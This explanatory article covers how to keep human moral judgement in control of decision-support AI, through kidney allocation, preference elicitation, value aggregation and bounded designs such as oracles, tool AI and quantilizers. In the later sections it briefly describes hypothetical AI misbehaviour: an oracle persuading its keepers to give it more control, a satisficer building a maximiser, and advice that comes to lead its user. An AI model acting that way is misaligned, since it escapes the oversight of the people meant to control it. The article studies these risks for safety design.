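# Keeping human moral judgement in control of machine decision support, through software or brain implants

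## Dividing a decision between human values and machine calculation

A decision support system prepares, ranks or recommends options for a person who makes the decision. In one form, a machine with limited goals and limited computing power works out the options and their likely consequences, and a person uses moral judgement to decide between them. Ordinary software can connect the two, and in principle a device that records or alters brain activity can too.

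Suppose a transplant doctor has one kidney and two patients who need it. A program estimates how each patient would fare with and without the kidney, and recommends one of them. With ordinary software, the doctor reads the estimates and recommendation on a screen, perhaps looks up the reasons, and enters a choice. With a brain implant, the same recommendation appears, but the implant records the brain's response before the doctor types anything. A decoder (a program that turns recorded neural activity into a command, word or rating) then classes that response as agreement or unease. The system treats agreement as permission to go ahead and unease as a reason to put the other patient forward, so it infers a decision from the doctor's reaction instead of requiring the doctor to make one.

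Hospitals already use software like the screen version, though for a narrower question. Allocation rules usually settle whose turn it is for a kidney, and the doctor decides whether to accept the organ for that patient or wait. UNOS's *Predictive analytics*, a page from the US organ-sharing network, describes a tool that shows how long the patient might wait for another offer and how likely the patient is to survive the next three years without a transplant. Fifteen transplant programmes tried it in 2022. Their acceptance rate for offers viewed on the mobile system rose from 16.8% to 19.7%, and a comparison with matched programmes indicated that the tool caused some of the increase. Predictions on a screen can therefore change what doctors do, although an acceptance rate does not measure whether patients did better. The University of Oxford's *Transplant* page describes a project that uses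 20 years of UK registry data to inform the same choice and shows the doctor the factors behind each prediction.

### Probabilities and values

The division of labour draws on decision analysis, a discipline that grew up in the 1950s and 1960s to help people choose under uncertainty. An analyst asks how likely each outcome of an option is and, separately, how good that outcome would be. The answer to the second question is a number called utility. The analyst then multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results:

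expected utility of option *a* = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the person picks option *a*, and u(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. The recommendation is the option with the highest total.

Suppose the program gives the following chances of being alive in five years. The figures are invented.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
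|---|---|---|
| Kidney goes to A | 95% | 40% |
| Kidney goes to B | 70% | 80% |

If each patient's survival counts as 1, giving the kidney to A scores 0.95 + 0.40 = 1.35 and giving it to B scores 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50, so the program recommends B. Now suppose A is much younger and the doctor thinks A's survival should count *w* times as much as B's. A becomes the better choice when 0.95*w* + 0.40 is greater than 0.70*w* + 0.80, which means *w* must be greater than 1.6. Better medical records could change the percentages in the table, but they could not determine *w*.

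*Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) traces the theory behind this calculation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and showed in 1947 that a person whose preferences among gambles obey certain axioms can be treated as maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to cases where the probabilities are not given, deriving both them and the utilities from the person's preferences. Frank Ramsey had already recognised, in essays published in 1931, that the two are intertwined. This is a problem for a machine that learns by watching the doctor, because the same choice can result from different values or from different estimates of the probabilities. A doctor who gives the kidney to A against advice may put more weight on the younger patient's survival, or may believe that B's chances without the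 kidney are much better than 40%.

Early decision analysts took their probabilities from people too. In his memoir *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002), one of the field's founders, recalls collecting estimates from engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. Their ranges were too narrow. Those that should have contained the true value half the time did so only a third of the time. Such overconfidence is one argument for leaving the forecasts to a machine, if it has good records to work from. Decision analysis also reached medicine early. In the mid-1960s the physician William Schwartz made his hospital rounds with a hand calculator and half a dozen students, all but drawing a tree of choices and outcomes and working backwards through it to choose a treatment.

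Ronald Howard, who named the field of decision analysis, wrote in 1968 that a decision maker is often most perplexed by "the specification of his own preferences". *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints that paper and a later one on life-and-death decisions. In the later paper, Howard held that only the person at risk, or an agent whom that person designates, may ethically use such methods to take risks with that person's life. The transplant doctor is in a harder position than Howard's decision maker because the two patients' interests conflict, so neither patient's preferences can settle who gets the kidney.

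### Two papers from 1960

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is a well-known early proposal for dividing thinking between people and computers. J. C. R. Licklider had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, putting it into comparable form and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers take over this "routinizable work" while people set the goals, choose the criteria, evaluate the results and handle rare situations for which the program had no routine.

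Licklider divided decisions between people and computers less sharply than later summaries suggest. He expected the computer to make elementary evaluations of proposed actions when a statistical analysis was possible. He also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines alone might come to dominate thinking in the distant future. He hoped to see brains and computers "coupled together very tightly", but the advances he listed as necessary, none of which required surgery, were in computer time-sharing, memory, programming languages and input and output equipment.

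Two months later the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper argued that a machine can produce more than its makers put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of play, draughts programs of the day could already beat their programmers. Wiener warned that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

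Wiener warned that a machine may be given the wrong purpose, and that a person may be too slow or too poorly informed to correct it in time. He also compared machines to slaves. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought the two did not go together, since a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. A machine that only gives advice could come to lead the person it advises in the same way.

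These worries are now part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment researchers care about the division of labour because people would not need to specify their values completely in advance. Wiener returned to that difficulty in 1964, when he imagined handing decisions to a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2019). A doctor who judges each case as it comes can notice that patient B has already waited six years, or that patient A is the only carer for two children, even if nobody told the program that such things count.

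This division saves only some of the work, however, because someone still has to tell the machine enough about values for it to select the options worth showing and the consequences worth reporting. The person also has to be present, informed and quick enough for every decision. Part of the approach's appeal therefore depends on the machine being a bounded reasoner, one that looks for good options within set limits on computing, scope or strength of optimisation.

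### The five steps of the loop

The arrangement works as a loop. The person supplies values, the machine generates options and gives advice, the person decides, and the results return as feedback. Any of these five steps can fail while the other four work as intended.

Designers can put values into a decision system by writing a rule, such as "count years of life", or through preference elicitation, in which people choose between or rate cases and researchers fit a model of their values to the answers. Researchers have tried this with choices between kidney patients. *Integrating Surgeon Expertise and AI* describes a related approach, a model that encodes the expertise of individual transplant surgeons and combines it with AI analysis. Such a model may pick up a surgeon's habits along with their values, and it may leave out considerations absent from the cases it learned from. It also matters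 whose values a system uses. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that a single human supervisor is adequate where everyone shares the goal, as with landing a plane safely, but that systems with wide social effects need values negotiated by the affected groups. Kidney allocation looks much more like a system with wide social effects than like landing a plane.

The options the machine presents may rest on poor predictions, or the best one may be missing. The program in the example compares A with B. It will not suggest a third patient, or a swap with another hospital, unless someone has provided for that. Licklider complained that the computers of his time required their programmers to foresee every alternative. Decision analysts also neglected the search for alternatives. Raiffa admits that his 1968 textbook paid little attention to identifying the problem, specifying the objectives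 and generating the alternatives, because the mathematics had captivated him.

Advice can mislead even when the calculation behind it is sound. A screen that displays only "Patient B" does not show that the answer would change if *w* were 1.7. *The Influence of AI Support on Surgeons’ Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant Cases* reports that transplant surgeons, organ coordinators and patient representatives emphasised AI features that users could interpret, leave switched off, and adjust to control how much information they see. An implant that responds to the doctor's first reaction could act before the doctor has read the reasons for the advice.

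When deciding, the doctor may accept the recommendation because it is there and time is short. Doctors must judge kidney offers quickly and often on incomplete information, according to the Fonds de recherche du Québec's *When AI Informs Decisions in Kidney Transplantation*, so this is a realistic worry. The doctor may also reject good advice. With an implant, the decoder may register unease about something else, such as the next operation, and count it as an objection to the recommendation.

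Feedback in transplantation is slow and incomplete. A graft may last for years, and nobody finds out how the other patient would have done with the same kidney. The doctor's choices provide information sooner, but if the system treats each approval as new evidence of the doctor's values, it will partly be learning from its own earlier advice. Wiener compared the lack of good feedback to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because they can no longer sense their body's position. A doctor who has full authority to overrule the program but no information about when to do so has a similar problem.

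### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person decides. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and the person can only stop it. In the kidney example, a doctor in the loop must choose A or B before anything happens. A doctor on the loop would be notified that the kidney is going to B and have perhaps ten minutes to object.

Many authors use the first term for both. Rahwan, for instance, describes a human-in-the-loop system as an automated process with a human operator who supervises it and handles the exceptions. He gives the operator two functions, catching and correcting misbehaviour and being accountable when the system causes harm. People can be held accountable even when they fail to catch the misbehaviour, and a doctor, for example, may be blamed for an error they had no real chance to spot.

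Speed matters most for a person on the loop, because the action goes ahead unless they stop it. Wiener gave the example of a driver whose car may already have hit the wall by the time he reacts. A person in the loop avoids this problem because the machine waits for approval, but the delay may put pressure on users to approve faster or to let the machine act alone.

### Kinds of brain-computer interface

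A brain-computer interface (BCI) links brain activity to a computer. The basic kinds differ in where the electrodes sit. Scalp electrodes, as in electroencephalography (EEG), require no surgery, but the skull weakens and blurs the signal. Surface electrodes lie on the brain and pick up activity from smaller areas. Penetrating electrodes go into the tissue and can record single neurons. Recording finer signals generally requires more invasive surgery, although one newer type of device travels through the jugular vein and records from inside a blood vessel.

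Reading means recording neural activity, and writing means changing it by stimulation. People with paralysis have used reading implants to move robotic arms and to send messages. Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, is a form of writing. A closed-loop device does both, recording brain activity and adjusting its stimulation in response. Unlike the loop in the kidney example, this one can make adjustments without anyone deciding on them.

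The implant in the kidney example would only need to read from the brain. A system that also wrote to the brain could alter the judgement it was supposed to consult, and some proposals go further and would merge person and AI into a single agent. Nobody has built a complete version of even the simpler system, in which an implant reads a person's moral judgement of a machine's recommendation and the machine acts on the result. The evidence about such a system comes from medical implants made for other purposes and from laboratory studies of its separate parts.

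## Turning human moral judgements into something a machine can use

Most people cannot state their moral values as numbers, but they can say which of two patients should get a kidney. Preference elicitation relies on this. Researchers fit a model to people's choices, and the model can then rank patients whom nobody in the survey considered.

### From choices to weights

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took the method from a first survey to a working program for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade those donors with each other.

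To choose the features, the researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often as something that should count (80 mentions, against 10 as something that should not), though the instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its total. Health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use came second (53 against 5), followed by general health (44 against 9) and having dependants (18 against 5). The researchers kept only the top three.

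Next they gave each feature two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Each person in a new group of 289 chose which patient in every pair should get a single kidney, which produced 8,092 choices. People usually answer such surveys by clicking on a screen, though researchers have also tried taking ratings from brain signals.

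The remaining steps are to fit weights to the choices and use them to predict new cases. A common tool is the logit model, which turns the difference between two patients' scores into the probability that a person chooses one over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA is patient A's score, calculated by multiplying the value of each of A's features by its weight and adding the results. The probability of choosing A is 50% if the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. A computer fits the weights by searching for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which is the same formula written with p = exp(u), making the probability pA / (pA + pB).

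Suppose the survey has produced the following weights for one doctor. They are invented.

| | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.10 per year | 20 | 12 |
| Dependent children | 0.40 per child | 2 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 0.15 per year | 1 | 6 |
| Score (u) | | 2.95 | 2.10 |

The difference is 0.85, so the model predicts that this doctor would choose A about 70% of the time. By these weights, one dependent child counts as much as four extra years of life. If the researchers had left children out of the survey and the other weights had stayed the same, the prediction would have been 51%.

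Only the ratios between the weights describe trade-offs, while their overall size describes how consistently the person chooses. Halving every weight still leaves one child worth four years of life, but it lowers the predicted chance of choosing A from 70% to 60%. A person with mild preferences and a person who answers carelessly can therefore end up with the same small weights.

### When the same person answers differently

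Most surveys of this kind ask each person each question only once, which is reliable only if people would give the same answer on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked for 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the smaller study and twice in the larger. The researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. Many participants did not finish, and the analysis covers the 19 people in the smaller study and 52 in the larger who gave at least 300 answers.

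On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants made their own usual choice about 99% of the time. They were less consistent on controversial pairs. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The two also differed in body weight and expected working hours. About 53% of answers favoured A, and participants departed from their own usual choice almost 14% of the time on average. The paper's summary gives a rate of around 10–18% for controversial pairs, while the averages for the individual pairs range from about 10% to 14%. Some people always gave the same answer to a controversial pair, and others chose each patient half the time. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

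Haste does not seem to explain this. In the larger study, people spent longer on answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10 seconds for the rest. They also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks probably explain few of these answers.

The closeness of the decision mattered more. The researchers fitted weights for each person and found that answers were less stable when that person's scores for the two patients were closer together (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the score gap). Some of this correlation may come from the fitting method, since changeable answers pull the fitted scores together, although the controversial pairs supplied only about a tenth of each person's answers.

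Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement on the other 20% comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices. When the researchers ran the same session-by-session procedure on answers generated by a perfectly consistent rule, the models agreed on only 88% of pairs. Real inconsistency therefore accounts for perhaps seven to nine of the 20 percentage points. Models of two different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, but those models were fitted to data from all sessions, so the comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

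How a designer should handle the inconsistency depends on its cause, and the researchers found no definitive evidence for a single cause. If it is random noise, collecting more answers will reveal the person's usual preference. The noise will make the fitted weights too small, but their ratios should be about right.

Changing answers can reflect indecision. Someone who finds two claims equal can choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without being inconsistent, and the longer response times and close scores fit this explanation well. A model that always picks a winner would then output a preference the person does not have. It would need a "no preference" option and perhaps a way to return such cases to a person, though people make mistakes too. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients still care about the outcome, even if the person choosing is indifferent.

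People may also change their minds. Suppose a doctor ignores waiting time in the first week and then, after talking to patients on dialysis, gives it a weight of 0.30 in the second. A model fitted to both weeks would estimate a weight near 0.15, a view the doctor has never held. Older answers should therefore count for less in this case. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, argue that any moral model used to control AI must be updatable by design, because people could always be wrong and cannot predict how their own views will develop. But a system that follows every new answer will also follow passing moods. Repeated switching within one session suggests noise or indecision, while a single lasting switch suggests a change of mind.

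Leaving out the difficult pairs would not solve the problem, because they show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other, which makes them the most useful pairs for fitting a model. People answer easy pairs more consistently, but those answers reveal much less about the weights.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Even a person whose answers never change may not decide by adding up weighted features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), asking each to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features should count and then talked through three pairs of patients, including two on which people in the stability study had often changed their answers.

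Half of the participants treated a feature in a way that a single weight cannot capture, such as by using a threshold. One counted dependants as yes or no, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Others thought waiting time mattered only after about five years, having heard from the interviewers that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several ignored small differences. The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants cared about children only if the children or the patient were young, and another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

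In the invented example, a second child adds another 0.40 to patient A's score, though it should add nothing for the participant who counted dependants as yes or no. A modeller can fix this by replacing the number of children with a yes-or-no feature, and can add a term for the children of young patients. But six features form 15 pairs that might interact, and features may also have thresholds. A few dozen answers from one person are too few to test all these possibilities. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining surveys with short interviews, so that people's explanations can help researchers choose what kind of model to fit.

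Some participants were also still forming their views during the interviews. Four of the 20 changed their opinion about a feature as they talked. One said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and some wanted information that the descriptions did not contain. In each of these cases, a survey would have recorded a choice but not the doubt behind it.

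Participants' explanations may not match how they decide, because people can leave out considerations they are unaware of. Some models also predict choices well without capturing anyone's reasoning. In the stability study, Boerstler and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees and can represent thresholds and interactions. These models matched about 90% of each participant's choices, but they are hard to inspect, so a doctor could not easily tell whether a model's answer was based on considerations the doctor would accept.

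In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 13 people thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One participant liked the idea that a computer could "do the cold math" and spare them any guilt about the result. But a person who no longer feels responsible for a decision may have less reason to check it.

### Asking a language model instead

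A designer could skip the survey and ask a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to make the moral judgement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's recorded choices about kidney patients with those of nine language models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded.

In one experiment, the researchers showed each model 14 pairs of patients 60 times. The models mostly shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but differed over dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer dependants. The models were also more rigid than people when features conflicted. Given the eight types of patient from the kidney-exchange survey, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking. People usually chose the younger patient too, but sometimes chose an older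 one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer.

Across the 14 pairs, people went against the majority in 17.31% of their answers. For the language models the range was 0.24% to 6.19%, so their answers were nearly deterministic even where people were divided. This compares one model with many people, and a single person asked repeatedly would also be fairly consistent. Participants in the stability study kept to their usual choice about 86% of the time even on hard pairs. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison reflects how people would use such a system, with one model advising on every case. A hospital that asked one of these models about a divisive pair 100 times might see none of the disagreement it would find among 100 people.

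The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across the whole range of pairs, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", did not make indecision common in any model.

Further training on human choices made the models better at predicting them. The researchers used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. They trained four smaller open models on each person's first 30 judgements and tested them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data (78%). When the options included a coin flip, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%.

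After this training the models did express indecision, but mostly on the wrong cases. More than 60% of their undecided answers came on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person was undecided. Newer models may do better. But to return the right cases to a doctor, a system would have to predict which cases people hesitate over, not just how often they hesitate.

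### Combining many people's judgements

A transplant programme serves a whole population, so one doctor's weights are not enough. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed fitting a model to each person's choices and merging these models into one summary of the population's preferences. In a new dilemma, the system uses the summary to estimate how people would rank the options, then applies a voting rule to the estimated rankings. Their data were about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

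The researchers proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in this set-up. The proof covers two standard models of choice, one of which reduces to the logit formula when there are only two options. In both, the option with the highest typical score in the summary model is always among the winners. This holds for any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The result offers only limited reassurance, because merging the individual models removes most of the disagreement before the vote.

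One argument for combining judgements is that one person's odd moral mistakes have little effect in a large group. Noothigattu and colleagues take this argument from earlier work by Vincent Conitzer and others. It holds when people make different mistakes, but combining judgements would not remove a prejudice that most of them share.

Freedman and colleagues gave their combined scores a smaller role. Their program first finds the largest number of medically compatible transplants that the exchange can achieve. If several plans reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. A favoured patient can therefore never displace two others. In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the share of patients who found a match stayed at about 62%, but patients of the most favoured type found one nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured type. The difference mainly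 affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, whose patients have so few other chances that even a tie-break can decide who gets a kidney.

Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using these scores as measures of benefit. Even if 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, treating the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues had the same doubt, so they replaced the scores with almost equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The simulated matches barely changed, so the ranking mattered for breaking ties but the size of the scores did not. This defence would fail for a program that weighed one favoured patient against two less favoured ones.

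A single set of weights also hides disagreement. Suppose 60 people care only about years of life gained, with a weight of 0.10 per year, and 40 care only about waiting time, with a weight of 0.30 per year. The average weights are 0.06 and 0.12. Patients A and B from the earlier example now score 1.32 and 1.44, so the program recommends B, even though 60 of the 100 people would choose A and nobody holds the averaged view. If the majority notices, they can change the result by answering as if each year of life gained had a weight of 0.20. This raises the average to 0.12, and A wins by 2.52 to 2.16.

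*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses this kind of averaging with a majority and a minority group. Averaging gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Whenever the two groups' strategies settle into a stable pattern (a pure-strategy equilibrium), the majority gets its way in every case, even though averaging looks like a compromise.

One way to remove the incentive to exaggerate is to draw a person at random for each decision and follow that person's values. A minority of 40% would then decide about 40% of cases. But someone with a rare and extreme view would occasionally decide who gets a kidney, and the paper concludes that this method has fundamental shortcomings of its own.

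*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) offers another reply to the objection. It keeps the models separate and has each one vote, under rules meant to give every group a fair share of influence over a long series of decisions. One test used Moral Machine data, with one model per country and runs of 100 decisions. This approach would suit a city funding many projects better than a hospital, where two patients with identical claims might get different answers because a different group's turn had come. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up to the tie-breaking work, also models people's differing preferences instead of assuming one shared set.

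If a person makes the final decision, the program does not have to reduce the disagreement to one answer. Dickerson and colleagues advise showing several plausible recommendations and how often each occurs. A doctor who reads that 53% of a panel favoured patient A learns that the choice is contested, which the recommendation "Patient A" alone would not show. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue before agreeing on a policy. An assembly takes far longer than a survey, but its members hear one another's reasons and can change their minds before anyone fits a model to their judgements.

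### Stretching a few careful judgements over many cases

Careful judgements are slow and expensive, so a designer may want to extend a small number of them to many cases. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a way to do this in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, a February 2025 essay on his website. People set up an open contest with simple rules instead of putting one AI in charge. Many AI systems (the engine) answer a very large set of questions, a human jury (the steering wheel) carefully answers a small sample of them, and the contest rewards the systems that best match the jury.

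*Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, by a member of staff at the Ethereum Foundation, explains the idea with a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. The AI system that best reproduces her 100 grades could then supply the other 900. If the 100 are a random sample and the systems have no advance information about which ones she will grade, agreement on them is a fair guide to agreement on the rest. A system that matches 90 of the 100 would probably match between about 83% and 95% of the grades she would give all 1,000. If many systems compete, the winner may do worse overall than its result on the sample suggests, since some will match the sample by luck.

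A random sample can easily miss unusual cases. If five of 1,000 kidney decisions raise a rare moral issue, 100 random checks will miss all five about 59% of the time. The jurors' inconsistency also limits the test. If they changed their answers as often as participants in the stability study, a system that always gave a juror's usual answer would still differ from about one in seven of that juror's answers on hard pairs. For the other 900 decisions, the jurors would control the standard but would not be in the loop, because they would not see the patients.

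Deep Funding, a scheme for dividing money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum relies on, has put the idea into practice. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a version in which bots, models and traders bet on how much a jury would say each project is worth to Ethereum. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the person who took over collecting the jury's judgements for one funding round, reports problems with incentives and describes an AI-based weighting model built to help jurors vote. Such help is understandable when jurors have to compare unfamiliar software, but it weakens the jury as an independent check. If jurors rely on weights that an AI system suggests, the betting will partly reward other AI systems for agreeing with it.

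## Machines that reason within limits and only advise

A model of someone's values, fitted to a few dozen of their choices, will contain errors. It may leave out dependants, or a clerk may have entered the wrong blood type, and some options will then score higher than they should. A machine that searches hard for the highest score is especially likely to pick one of these options, because the errors push them up the ranking. Designers can respond by limiting how hard the machine searches, what it may do with the result, or both.

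### What "bounded" can mean

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, studied the *bounded rationality* of people and firms, which have limited time and ability to deliberate. He focused mainly on satisficing, in which a decision maker sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it. A transplant coordinator might stop at the first plan that gives every recipient at least a 90% chance of surviving the year. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit this work with describing how real decision makers behave, but note that it produced no general framework for designing a limited agent.

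Their own proposal, from 1995, is *bounded optimality*. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which no machine can do in a complicated environment because calculation takes time. A chess program that finds the right move but needs 10⁵⁰ times too long will lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action:

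l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments it may face, each with a probability. V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments.

In one example, a machine has rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline of eight seconds, the best program runs the seven-second rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, that rule finishes in time 30% of the time and earns 0.21 on average, while the five-second rule earns 0.25.

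A bounded-optimal machine pursues the utility function its designer chose as well as its hardware allows, which does not necessarily make it cautious. If that function gives no weight to dependants, a faster computer will only help the machine pursue its goal more effectively without regard for them. Satisficing, or accepting the first plan that looks good enough, offers little more protection, because that plan may specify the wrong blood type. *New paper* (2015), a summary of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a satisficing machine might build a maximising one, because that can be a very effective way to reach its target.

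A designer who wants a bounded reasoner for safety must therefore set limits deliberately and keep them when the hardware improves. The designer might limit the program's scope, so that it only ranks kidney plans, or its strength, so that it does not push the score as high as it can.

### Oracles, tools and approval

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed the *oracle*, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered machines far more intelligent than people, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. For example, it might persuade its keepers to give it more control.

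An oracle can also do harm without any such plan. Suppose it predicts that patient B would lose a transplanted kidney within a year. If doctors then follow up with B less carefully, the forecast may come true partly because the oracle made it. Training that rewards accurate forecasts would still reward this one.

Some answers are easy to check. A coordinator can confirm that a chain of kidney swaps respects everyone's blood type much faster than they could find the chain, but no similar test exists for a claim that one patient's survival matters more than another's. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) still listed oracles among the most promising medium-term proposals, along with regulation, confinement and merging with machines.

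Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a plainer design called *tool AI*. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the organisation now called MIRI for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Tools and agents both calculate which action does best on some measure, but a tool then displays the calculation in a form people can use, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in most or all modern software. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, since neither step includes an instruction to win the user's agreement.

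Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, treated tool AI as a planning oracle, though Karnofsky had tried to distinguish tools from oracles. How much the distinction helps depends on what the user can understand. A driver can judge a route by looking at the map, but a commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that people might follow a large and complicated plan without fully understanding it. Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, reports Armstrong's related worry that a plan's summary may omit a drawback that matters to people. No screen can show every consequence of a plan, so the program that writes the summary needs some model of what its users care about.

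The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which can act by themselves but choose actions by a human overseer's standards. For each possible action, the machine estimates how highly the overseer would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess program would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if better ones exist. The overseer's judgement therefore limits the machine, but Christiano expected its mistakes to be milder. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, the machine would choose carelessly too, but it probably wouldn't work against the overseer to reach a goal of its own.

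The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, the machine estimates that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and predicts that the overseer will know whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the machine crosses. If the overseer would instead rate a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, the machine takes the detour.

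A machine that learns to predict approval from past ratings has the same problems as a model fitted to people's choices between kidney patients. For example, people's answers change from day to day. If the machine searches widely for the action with the highest predicted rating, it will also tend to find actions that people overrate.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit the search itself. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution γ, which gives a probability for each possible action and which people already trust. It might represent how likely a competent person is to take each action. The machine then does the following:

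1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps the best ones, going down the ranking until their probabilities under γ add up to a chosen fraction q.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With q = 0.01 the machine chooses from the top 1%. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

Suppose a kidney exchange has 10,000 possible plans, and an experienced coordinator is equally likely to draw up any of them. In one plan, a clerk's error makes an impossible transplant look like a perfect match, which gives that plan the highest score. The coordinator would pick it 1 time in 10,000, and a maximiser would pick it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it would pick the faulty one 1 time in 100.

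The general bound follows from the way the machine picks. The kept actions had a total probability of q and must now have a total probability of 1, so the machine divides each one's probability by q. Every other action gets a probability of zero. If the cut-off falls partway through an action's probability, only the part above the cut-off counts. Writing Q(*a*) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*, this means that for every action:

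Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / q

Now let c(*a*) be the expected harm from action *a*, which cannot be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(*a*) c(*a*) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(*a*) c(*a*)

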